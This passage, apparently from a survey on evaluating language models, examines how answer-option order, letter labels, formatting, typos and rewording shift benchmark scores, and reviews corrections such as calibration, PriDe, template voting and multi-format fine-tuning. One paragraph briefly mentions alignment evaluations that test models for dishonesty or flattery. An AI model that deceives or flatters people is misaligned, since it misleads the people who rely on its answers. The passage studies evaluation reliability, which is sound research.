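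Studies of judges can create format effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its templates reversed the meaning of the two answers. Judges that answered both versions correctly therefore appeared inconsistent, which inflated the measured sensitivity of every judge.

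## Option order and preferred answers in multiple-choice tests

A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question still has to choose an option, and many models favour certain options regardless of their content. If a model answers "A" too often, it may prefer the letter A or whichever option comes first. An ordinary test can't distinguish these preferences because A always comes first.

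### What a preference does to a score

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions. It guesses on the rest, picking A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% of the time each. If every right answer is A, it scores 60% + 40% × 0.7 = 88%. If every right answer is D, it scores 64%. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a quarter of its guesses are right and it scores 70%, the same as if it had no preference among the letters.

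The overall score on a balanced test therefore doesn't reveal the preference, but the share of answers given to each letter does. This model would answer A on 43% of the questions and each other letter on 19%.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every right answer in MMLU to the same letter and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
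|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA-30B was 14 points behind GPT-3.5 with the options in their original order and 3 points ahead when the correct answer was always A. Models of different sizes trained on the same data did not all favour the same letter, so letter frequency in the training data can't fully explain these preferences.

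### Telling a letter from a position

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for the best and worst accuracy that reordering the answer options could produce. On MMLU's abstract algebra questions, GPT-4 scored 57% in the original order, 27% in the worst case and 80% in the best. They chose the orders knowing the right answers, so the last two scores are limits, not what an evaluator would get from an ordinary shuffle.

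They suggest that reordering the options changes a model's answer when the model is unsure between two or three leading options and their position then determines its choice. To support this, they removed the options the models had ranked least likely and kept the rest in order. Accuracy barely changed, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing between the leading options. But their reordering gave each option a new letter as well as a new position, so the results don't show which of the two mattered.

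Zheng and colleagues made two further changes to separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that the options might be labelled B, D, A, C from top to bottom. A model that prefers the letter A then tends to choose it wherever it appears, while a model that prefers the first position no longer favours a particular letter. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, which leaves only the preference for position.

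A model's imbalance across answer options can be measured by calculating its accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is A, B, C or D and taking the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. The imbalance therefore seems to have come much more from the letters than from the positions of the options.

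However, removing the letters also changes the task. GPT-3.5 had to write out a whole option, and for the open models Zheng and colleagues compared the likelihoods of whole options instead of single letters. The results varied between models. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced imbalance without letters, and Llama-2-70B's imbalance increased slightly on MMLU.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found the shuffling results inconclusive because the effect on the imbalance varied widely between models. They also replaced the letters A to D with other symbols, including rare ones with no natural order. Every model became less accurate and most became more biased, so the problem is not specific to familiar letters. Both preferences evidently exist, but these experiments do not establish how much each contributes in general.

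### Shuffled options and leaderboard ranks

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the options in MMLU and reported drops of 6% to 27% for ten open models. Their measure counts a question only if the model gets it right in both the original and a shuffled version, so it can never exceed the original score, and the drops are not drops in ordinary accuracy. The model in the example above would score 70% on a balanced test but only 62.5% on this measure, because it would guess right both times on one in sixteen of the questions it doesn't know. A model that guessed evenly would get the same two scores.

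The same arithmetic predicts most of the reported drops. Suppose that each model either knows an answer in every order or guesses afresh each time, with a one-in-four chance of being right. An original score *a* then implies that it knows a share *k* of the answers, and *k* gives its expected score on the stricter measure:

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}, \qquad \text{expected score} = k + \frac{1-k}{16}$$

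| Model | Original score | Right in both, observed | Right in both, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Yi-34B | 75.8% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 46.5% | 49.1% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |

None of the ten models falls more than 3.6 points short of the expected score. Most of the drop can be explained without letter or position preferences. Part of the rest may come from losing a helpful order, since Gupta and colleagues found that over 95% of MMLU questions list their options logically, for example with numbers from low to high.

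Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes to the options or the scoring could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking of 11 models on MMLU. They also shuffled the options in three subjects, after rewriting questions that had options such as "all of the above". Five models changed rank, and Yi-6B fell from third to ninth. This test had only about 300 questions, so some of the changes are probably noise. Mistral-7B, for example, gained a place by scoring one point more. Yi-6B lost 8.3 points, which is harder to attribute to noise.

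The results for fixed positions are more extreme. Llama-2-7B scored 42% in the original order, last of the 11 models. It scored 66% and came first when every right answer was at A, but only 23% when every right answer was at D. Benchmarks don't normally put all their right answers in one position, but these results show how much a weak model's score can depend on where the right answers are.

### Option order in models of 2025 and 2026

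Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with fixed positions on newer models. The table shows the gap between the best and worst position on MMLU, in percentage points:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
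| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but the gaps for direct answers only partly support this. The smallest model had by far the largest gap, but Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 a larger one than DeepSeek-V3.2. Chain of thought without examples helped more consistently and kept every gap to about five points or less.

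That holds only for English. With the same chain-of-thought prompt, the gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages tested. Li and colleagues also describe reasoning models as nearly immune, but their evidence for multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek-V4 had little bias left to remove.

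A changed answer after reordering is not always an effect of order, because commercial models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, checked this by also asking 535 MMLU questions twice in the same order. The table shows how often two answers from the same OpenAI model disagreed:

| Model | Same order twice | Two different orders |
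|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the same question was repeated. Researchers who had not repeated the questions could have attributed all the changed answers to option order. Ok and colleagues detected no letter preference in any of the three models, although they asked for a one-letter reply, which leaves no room for written reasoning.

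*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports similar stability on the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed the results of leading models such as GPT-5 on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, and of small models on 25% to 30%. The small models gained about as many right answers as they lost. The study takes this as a sign of randomness rather than a position preference, but a model that prefers A would also gain and lose about equally, since a random shuffle moves right answers onto A as often as off it. The study's better evidence against a position preference is that the chosen letters did not differ significantly from an even spread.

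### Measuring a preference on an empty input

An evaluator who can measure a model's preference can try to remove it from the answers. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed contextual calibration for this purpose in *Calibrate Before Use*. They designed it for target words such as "Positive" and "Negative", but the same idea applies to option letters.

They gave GPT-3 two solved film reviews, one negative and one positive, followed by "N/A" in place of a new review. An unbiased model should give each answer 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method divides the probability of each answer *y* for a real input *x* by its probability for the empty one:

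$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A})}$$

Zhao and colleagues write this correction as multiplying the vector of probabilities by $W = \mathrm{diag}(\hat{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}$, where $\hat{p}_{\text{cf}}$ holds the probabilities for the empty input. If GPT-3 gives a review 58% "Positive" and 42% "Negative", dividing by the empty-input probabilities of 0.618 and 0.382 gives corrected scores of 0.58/0.618 ≈ 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 ≈ 1.10, so the answer becomes "Negative".

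The preference depends partly on the prompt. GPT-3 tended to repeat answers that were frequent in the worked examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. It also favoured words that are common in pretraining text. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

The method assumes that "N/A" carries no content and that the model has the same preference on real inputs. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found that this assumption fails for pairs of sentences. When "N/A" replaces both sentences, the model favours "entailment", probably because the two texts match. Calibration then treats this reaction to overlapping text as a general preference, so the division lowers the score of "entailment" for every real pair.

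*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, but Zhou and colleagues found that this also failed on a sentence-pair task. They instead average the model's probabilities over a batch of real test items, which works best if the right answers in the batch are roughly balanced. If 90% of the reviews in a batch are positive, a good model's average will favour "Positive", and removing that tendency will create errors.

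### Estimating a preference from reordered options

Zheng and colleagues designed a correction specifically for multiple-choice questions, called PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of a preference for that letter and a judgment of the option next to it. For question *q* with its options in order *I*,

$$P(d_i \mid q, I) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) \; P_{\text{content}}(o_{I(i)} \mid q)$$

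where *d*ᵢ is a letter and *o* with index *I*(*i*) is the option that stands beside it. The tester rotates the *n* options until each has appeared once beside every letter. In the sum of the logarithms over these rotations, the judgments of the options contribute the same amount to every letter, so any remaining difference comes from the letters:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I} \log P(d_i \mid q, I)\right)$$

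The softmax turns these averages back into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose a model answering a two-option question favours the right option by 3 to 2 and the letter A by 2 to 1. When the right option is at A, the model gives A a probability of 75%. When the right option is at B, it still gives A 57% and so answers wrongly. The formula recovers the letter preference as 67% for A and 33% for B. Dividing the model's probabilities in the second case by these values gives 0.57/0.67 ≈ 0.86 for A and 0.43/0.33 ≈ 1.29 for B, which changes the answer to B, the right option.

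PriDe does this for a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and applies the average preference to the rest. It doesn't need the correct answers, but it needs the model's probabilities. Zheng and colleagues had to estimate these probabilities for GPT-3.5 from 100 sampled answers per question. They also found that accuracy could fall slightly when the sample came from a very different subject than the other questions. The method removes letter and position preferences together, because an option's letter and position change together in the rotations.

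PriDe cannot supply missing knowledge. Ok and colleagues make this clear with a formula for tests that put every option beside every letter equally often:

$$\mathrm{SD}(f) = F \times \mathrm{SD}(g)$$

Here *f* is the share of all answers that falls on each letter, *F* is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes with the order, and *g* is the share of answers on each letter for those questions alone. The model at the start of this section has an *F* of about 40%, and its guesses are split 70, 10, 10 and 10, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Multiplying that by *F* gives about 10 points, the standard deviation of its overall shares of 43, 19, 19 and 19. A perfect correction would make the guesses even, but the model would still be guessing on 40% of the questions.

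That is roughly what Ok and colleagues found across 41 open models. On questions with at least three options, PriDe cut the gap between the best and worst placement of the right answers from 16.7 points to 9.6, but hardly changed *F*. The order of the options reversed the ranking of 15.4% of model pairs with or without PriDe.

Asking each question again with the options reversed and multiplying the two probabilities for each option reduced *F* and lowered the reversals to 10.6%. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. Much of the added stability therefore came from consistently wrong answers.

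### Questions without a right answer

Researchers also give models opinion surveys to find out which values or groups of people they represent. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, all now several generations old. All 43 models had a substantial bias involving the letter A. Reversing the order of the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women.

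When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different option orders, the answers of models without instruction tuning were spread almost evenly across the options. A model that always answers "A" would produce the same average, so this result doesn't show that a model holds a balanced view. The even averages also make the models look most similar to whichever groups of people have the most evenly divided answers.

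Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, directly compared objective and belief-style questions. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of each, including MMLU and the World Values Survey. For each question they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer, so 1 means that the answer never changed:

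| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that belief-style answers are less stable and that changing the option order reduces stability the most. But a consistency of 0.485 is suspiciously low for objective questions. The most common answer to a question must occur at least as often as the right one, so consistency cannot be lower than average accuracy. If they compared the options chosen, the models got fewer than half of these fairly easy questions right. If they compared letters, a model that chose the same option in every order would wrongly count as inconsistent. They write that they tracked the correct answer through each shuffle "when one exists", but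 questions about values have no correct answer to track.

Format changes do not reorder the options, so the figures of 0.873 and 0.743 do not have this problem. They are better evidence that a model's answers about values are less stable than its answers about facts.

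## How much sensitivity remains in recent models, and what reduces it

Most of the large format effects described so far come from models released in 2023 and 2024. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, March 2026, revised October 2026) tested two more recent commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

### Fifteen ways to change a question

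They took six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA) and changed the questions in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos; missing function words such as "of"; spaces around punctuation; random runs of spaces; merged words; split words |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end |
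| Added text | A persona; an emotional appeal; an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | New words; new sentence structure; free rewording |

Only the padding and extra spaces are format changes in Sclar and colleagues' sense. The typos are also much more frequent than in ordinary typing, because by default each word has a 50% chance of getting one.

Romanou and colleagues say a change preserves a question's meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with the four riskiest changes, and it found only five failures, such as a missing "of" that made a quantity ambiguous. But a question can stay answerable yet still become harder to read, so part of the drop after typos reflects how well a model copes with damaged text rather than how it reacts to formatting changes like a missing colon.

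### How far accuracy falls

The table shows accuracy on the original questions and the drop, in percentage points, for the most harmful change in each group. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, without worked examples:

| Model | Original | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
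| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, and model size made little difference. Padding hurt the open models much more than the commercial ones. GPT-4o's paraphrases had almost no effect on any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by using more standard language.

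Small differences in this table are hard to interpret. For example, adding five spaces at each end raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 1.5 points, for no obvious reason. Taking the worst of several changes also exaggerates each drop somewhat.

The abstract's figure of about 21% for the fall in average performance is for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, with quotation marks around the question. Part of that fall may come from answers the scoring program couldn't read, since it accepted an answer only inside a special tag. When the prompt also contained worked examples, quotation marks cut this model's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, far below the 20–25% expected from guessing on questions with four or five options. The most likely reason is that the model often gave no answer the program could read.

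GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under ten quite different changes, from spaces around punctuation to a complete paraphrase, but less than one point under every kind of padding. Memorisation of some questions could explain a small loss when their text changed, but GPT-5 also lost four points when the only change was an added persona. Something other than the wording may have differed between the runs. The size of the loss also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for the most harmful paraphrase.

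Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning because many evaluators use it that way to save money. In that mode it scored slightly below Qwen3-4B on the original questions, so the results are weak evidence of how GPT-5 behaves at full effort. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Two tests with written answers produced larger drops. On the programming problems of HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied these changes into their programs, for example by writing "numbe r" for "number". However, a HumanEval prompt is the beginning of a Python program, where a space inside a name is an error, so the changes also altered the task.

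On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 53.8% to 49.2%. Both models' scores without padding are suspiciously low, since the much smaller OLMo-3-7B reached 90% on GSM8K in Batorski and colleagues' search for unrelated prompts. Failures to extract the answer may explain part of the low scores and part of the drop.

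### Changes in rank

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each change. A single change altered the order in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the ranking most, with average rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 when the prompt had no worked examples. Spaces around punctuation changed it least, with a correlation of 0.91.

The 63% includes cases in which only two neighbouring models swapped places. With six models, one such swap gives a correlation of 0.94. Most of the averages are lower than that, so some reorderings must have been larger.

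A ranking based on one benchmark and one wording is fragile, but averaging over all six multiple-choice benchmarks removes much of the problem. When the six models are ranked by average accuracy without worked examples, nine of the 15 changes leave the order unchanged, and each of the other six swaps one pair of neighbours. In four of those six cases the pair is Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, which were less than two points apart before the change.

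### Separating difficulty from wording

A model's answers to a benchmark vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and the same question may get a right answer in one wording and a wrong one in another. *Brittlebench* separates these with a standard result about variance. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the wording. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{wording}}$$

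The first term is the variance of the questions' average scores. The second is the variance of scores across wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total variance.

Suppose a model answers three questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Right answers | Average score | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
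| Second | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The variance of the three average scores is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 1/6. The average of the last column is 0.25/3 = 1/12. They sum to 1/4, the variance of twelve answers when half are right. The brittleness score is (1/12)/(1/4), or one third.

Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models. The two commercial models had lower total variance, but wording still accounted for more than a quarter of it. For example, a model that is right 78% of the time has a total variance of 0.78 × 0.22 ≈ 0.17, and a quarter of that is about 0.043. Wording would account for the same amount if a coin toss decided the answer to about 17% of the questions in each wording and the other answers never changed.

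A high score does not necessarily mean that many answers change. Compare two invented models:

| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 2% | 0% | 51% |
| Model B | 50% | 20% | 30% | 21% |

Model A is unstable on a tenth as many questions as model B, but its score is more than twice as high because almost nothing else about its answers varies. Romanou and colleagues use this effect to explain why wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They think many models are now about equally competent on these tests, so the models differ mainly in how robust they are to wording.

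Saturation is a reasonable explanation for the MMLU results but a less convincing one for GPQA, which is very hard for the smaller open models. A model that guesses anew each time a question is reworded has the same chance of being right on every question, so nearly all of the variance in its results is attributed to wording. Guessing could therefore produce a high brittleness score on a hard test, just as saturation does on an easy one. Saturation also fits the ARC results poorly, because ARC is fairly easy, yet question difficulty accounted for most of its variance.

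The score has other limits, several of which Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each version of a question once, so random variation between runs counts as an effect of wording. This matters most for commercial models such as GPT-6 Luna, which changed many of its answers when Ok and colleagues asked it the same questions again. The score also depends on the choice of changes, since harsher ones would raise it. It can also understate sensitivity, because it misses every case in which a new wording turns one wrong answer into another.

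### Chain of thought and damaged questions

Romanou and colleagues tested whether a model that reasons before it answers can recover the meaning of a damaged question. They tried three word-level changes on Claude Opus 4.5: typos, missing function words and extra spaces between words.

| | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points | 35% |
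| With chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points | 34% |

Chain of thought reduced the drop by 0.41 points, a statistically significant but tiny amount. The last column, calculated from the first two, makes even that benefit doubtful. The error rate grew by about a third either way, from 8.00% to 10.79% without chain of thought and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it. Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate in general but hardly protected it against damaged text in particular.

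These drops are smaller than in the main results, where the same three kinds of change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 to 6.5 points. The chain-of-thought analysis leaves out questions for which the program could not extract an answer, so unreadable answers may explain part of the larger drops. The two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently.

To find out why reasoning helped so little, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the written reasoning from 0 to 100. Ratings were about two points lower for changed questions, and reasoning that led to right answers tended to be rated higher. They conclude that reasoning helps only when the changes have not damaged the reasoning too. This is plausible, but GPT-5 was also given the correct answers. It may have rated some reasoning lower for leading to the wrong option, despite an instruction to ignore this.

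The newest commercial models may be less sensitive, at least to milder changes. Reordering the options did not affect GPT-6.1 Sol, but that test did not include typos or padding.

### Medical questions and alignment evaluations

Sensitivity to rewording is more serious when people act on a model's answers, as in medicine. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and the medical model BioBERT, on reworded multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA. Some changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", and others rearranged the sentences, for example by turning active ones into passives. Alkaeed reports that the models mostly handled the synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed, and that training on medical text did not prevent these failures.

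One of his examples is a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. With the original text, the model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and returned the two requested fields. With synonyms, it gave the same diagnosis but renamed the fields. With rearranged sentences, it changed the diagnosis to pulmonary edema. A strict scoring program might mark both later answers wrong, but only the changed diagnosis could harm a patient.

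Some of Alkaeed's substitutions change the meaning. His method can replace "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). Some answers may therefore have changed because the question was changed or garbled. His result for sentence structure also differs from that of *Brittlebench*, where new sentence structure lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points. This may be because Alkaeed tested older models or produced his variants differently.

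The same concern applies to alignment evaluations, which test models for behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery. If an evaluator uses a single wording, a bad result could come from a general tendency of the model or from that prompt. Trying other wordings helps only if the evaluator also repeats the original prompt several times, because answers to the same prompt may vary just as much by chance. It is also harder to tell which rewordings keep the meaning of the request. A typo doesn't change a request for dishonest advice, but presenting the request as hypothetical does, so a model could reasonably respond differently.

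Kamal and colleagues found that models' answers about values were unstable even when they changed only the format. This is a reason to take seriously the possibility that rewording could reverse the verdict of an alignment evaluation, but it does not establish how often that would happen.

### Calibration and averaging

Attempts to reduce format sensitivity can also help explain its cause. If correcting a model's preference for certain answers removes most of the spread across formats, formats probably act largely by shifting that preference. If training on many formats removes it, the model may have been trained on too few before.

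Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared several remedies on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They used 52 tasks from the collection that Sclar and colleagues had used, and similar changes to capitals, separators, spacing and option labels. For each task they measured the spread over ten formats, first with an ordinary prompt containing two worked examples and then with each remedy. The table shows on how many models the average spread was significantly lower:

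| Remedy | Lower spread | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 models | Higher on all eight |
| Averaging over templates | 4 of 8 models | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 models | Much higher |

Batch calibration, the correction by Zhou and colleagues, removes a model's average preference for each answer in a given format. If a double colon makes a model favour "yes" by the same amount on every item, the correction removes that preference completely and leaves the differences between items unchanged. Its success on six models suggests that formats often push all answers in one direction without destroying the model's ability to tell the items apart. This could also explain how a format can lower accuracy to far below chance.

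Batch calibration needs fairly balanced labels, so Seleznyov and colleagues also removed items from each task until 90% of the remaining items had the same label. This hurt batch calibration more than any other method. Its average rank among five methods, where 1 is best, worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the ordinary prompt at 2.7.

Template averaging means asking a model each question in several formats and averaging the answer probabilities. Accuracy fell because one bad format could distort the average. Seleznyov and colleagues therefore tried a majority vote on two larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, using ten of the tasks. Voting lowered the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, without reducing accuracy. Even before voting, both models were much steadier than Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose spreads on these tasks were 16.1 and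 19.0 points. On some individual tasks, however, the larger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points.

A vote over several formats would be steadier than a single format even if the model had not improved, just as an average of several measurements is steadier than one. The success of voting is therefore little evidence about what causes format sensitivity. Calibration and averaging leave the model unchanged, so they cannot carry over to an unseen format the way training might. The tester has to estimate a new correction for each format or generate several answers to every question.

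Seleznyov and colleagues also found that scoring written answers was more sensitive to format than likelihood scoring on all eight models. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with likelihood scoring. Hua and colleagues found the reverse, but the two studies scored written answers differently. Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match after some tidying, so a correct answer with a few extra words could count as wrong, whereas Hua and colleagues used a model judge that would accept it.

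### Rewriting the prompt

Another approach is to repair the prompt before the model answers. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, gave the model Qwen-plus 12,000 instructions, each in its original form and in ten rewritten versions. Grok-4-fast scored the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with high average scores also had less variable scores and more often contained technical terms and explicit orders such as "compare and contrast". Xie and colleagues then built a program that adds such terms and orders to a prompt. They report that it reduced the variance in scores by 40.7% on programming tasks, with no loss in average quality.

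They call the link between high and steady scores a scaling law, but any scale with a maximum would produce some of it, because eleven responses that average 95 out of 100 cannot vary as much as eleven that average 60. Some of the rewritten instructions were also deliberately vague or full of irrelevant background, so a worse response to them was not always a failure of the model. The repair works partly by making the request more specific, for instance by turning "Fix the code" into a request to debug it according to syntax standards. That can be good advice for users, but it changes what they asked for, so it is weak evidence about sensitivity to prompts with the same meaning.

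### Fine-tuning on varied formats

In the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, fine-tuning did little to reduce the spread, even though the training examples appeared in many formats. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Accuracy rose a lot because the models now had labelled examples to learn from, but the spread fell significantly on only one model, stayed about the same on six, and rose on one. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to the same example in two formats made both accuracy and spread worse than they were with fine-tuning alone.

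They also tested new combinations of familiar parts, such as a separator and a capitalization style that had each appeared in training but never together. Accuracy and stability hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the training carried over to unseen formats, because the training had added so little stability to begin with. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt.

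Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, varied something larger, the type of question. Starting from 11,842 multiple-choice questions, they had language models write true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions, with three wordings of each type. A model solved a question in one type if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. They then fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open model, either on all four types or on extra multiple-choice questions only:

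| GLM4-9B | Solved in at least one type | Solved in all four types | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.7% | 12.1% | 47.7% |
| All four types | 92.2% | 19.6% | 52.7% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 53.2% |

Training on multiple-choice questions improved multiple-choice accuracy but did not increase the number of questions solved in all four types. Liu and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the amount of training. The multiple-choice training set was less than half the size of the full four-type set, so they also tested a mixture the same size as the multiple-choice set, in which a random 30% of the questions appeared in all four types. After training on this mixture, GLM4-9B solved 17.0% of the questions in all four types.

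Their main measure of robustness divides the second column by the first, which gives 16% before training and 21% after training on all four types. But the first column includes many lucky guesses. A model that guessed every true-or-false and multiple-choice answer, guessing anew for each wording, would solve about 58% of the questions in at least one type. Guessing rarely helps on fill-in-the-blank questions, so starting from those gives a cleaner measure. Of the questions GLM4-9B solved in that type, it also solved 49% in all three other types before training, 60% after training on all four types, and 53% after training on multiple choice alone. The improvement is therefore real, but training on a single type also produced part of it.

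Switching between these four question types changes the task more than switching separators does. A multiple-choice question gives information in its options that an open-ended question doesn't, and people can't always recall an answer they would recognise. A gap between the types may therefore be a normal feature of knowledge. The researchers also trained and tested on the same four types, so it is unclear whether the gain would extend to a fifth.

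The only test outside this collection used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Training on all four question types raised accuracy there by about one point on multiple-choice and open-ended questions and by almost nothing on true-or-false ones. Model size affected consistency more than training did. Before this training, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the original collection in all four types, more than the smaller model solved after training. Training raised GLM4-32B's figure to 31.1%.

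### Conflicts between templates during training

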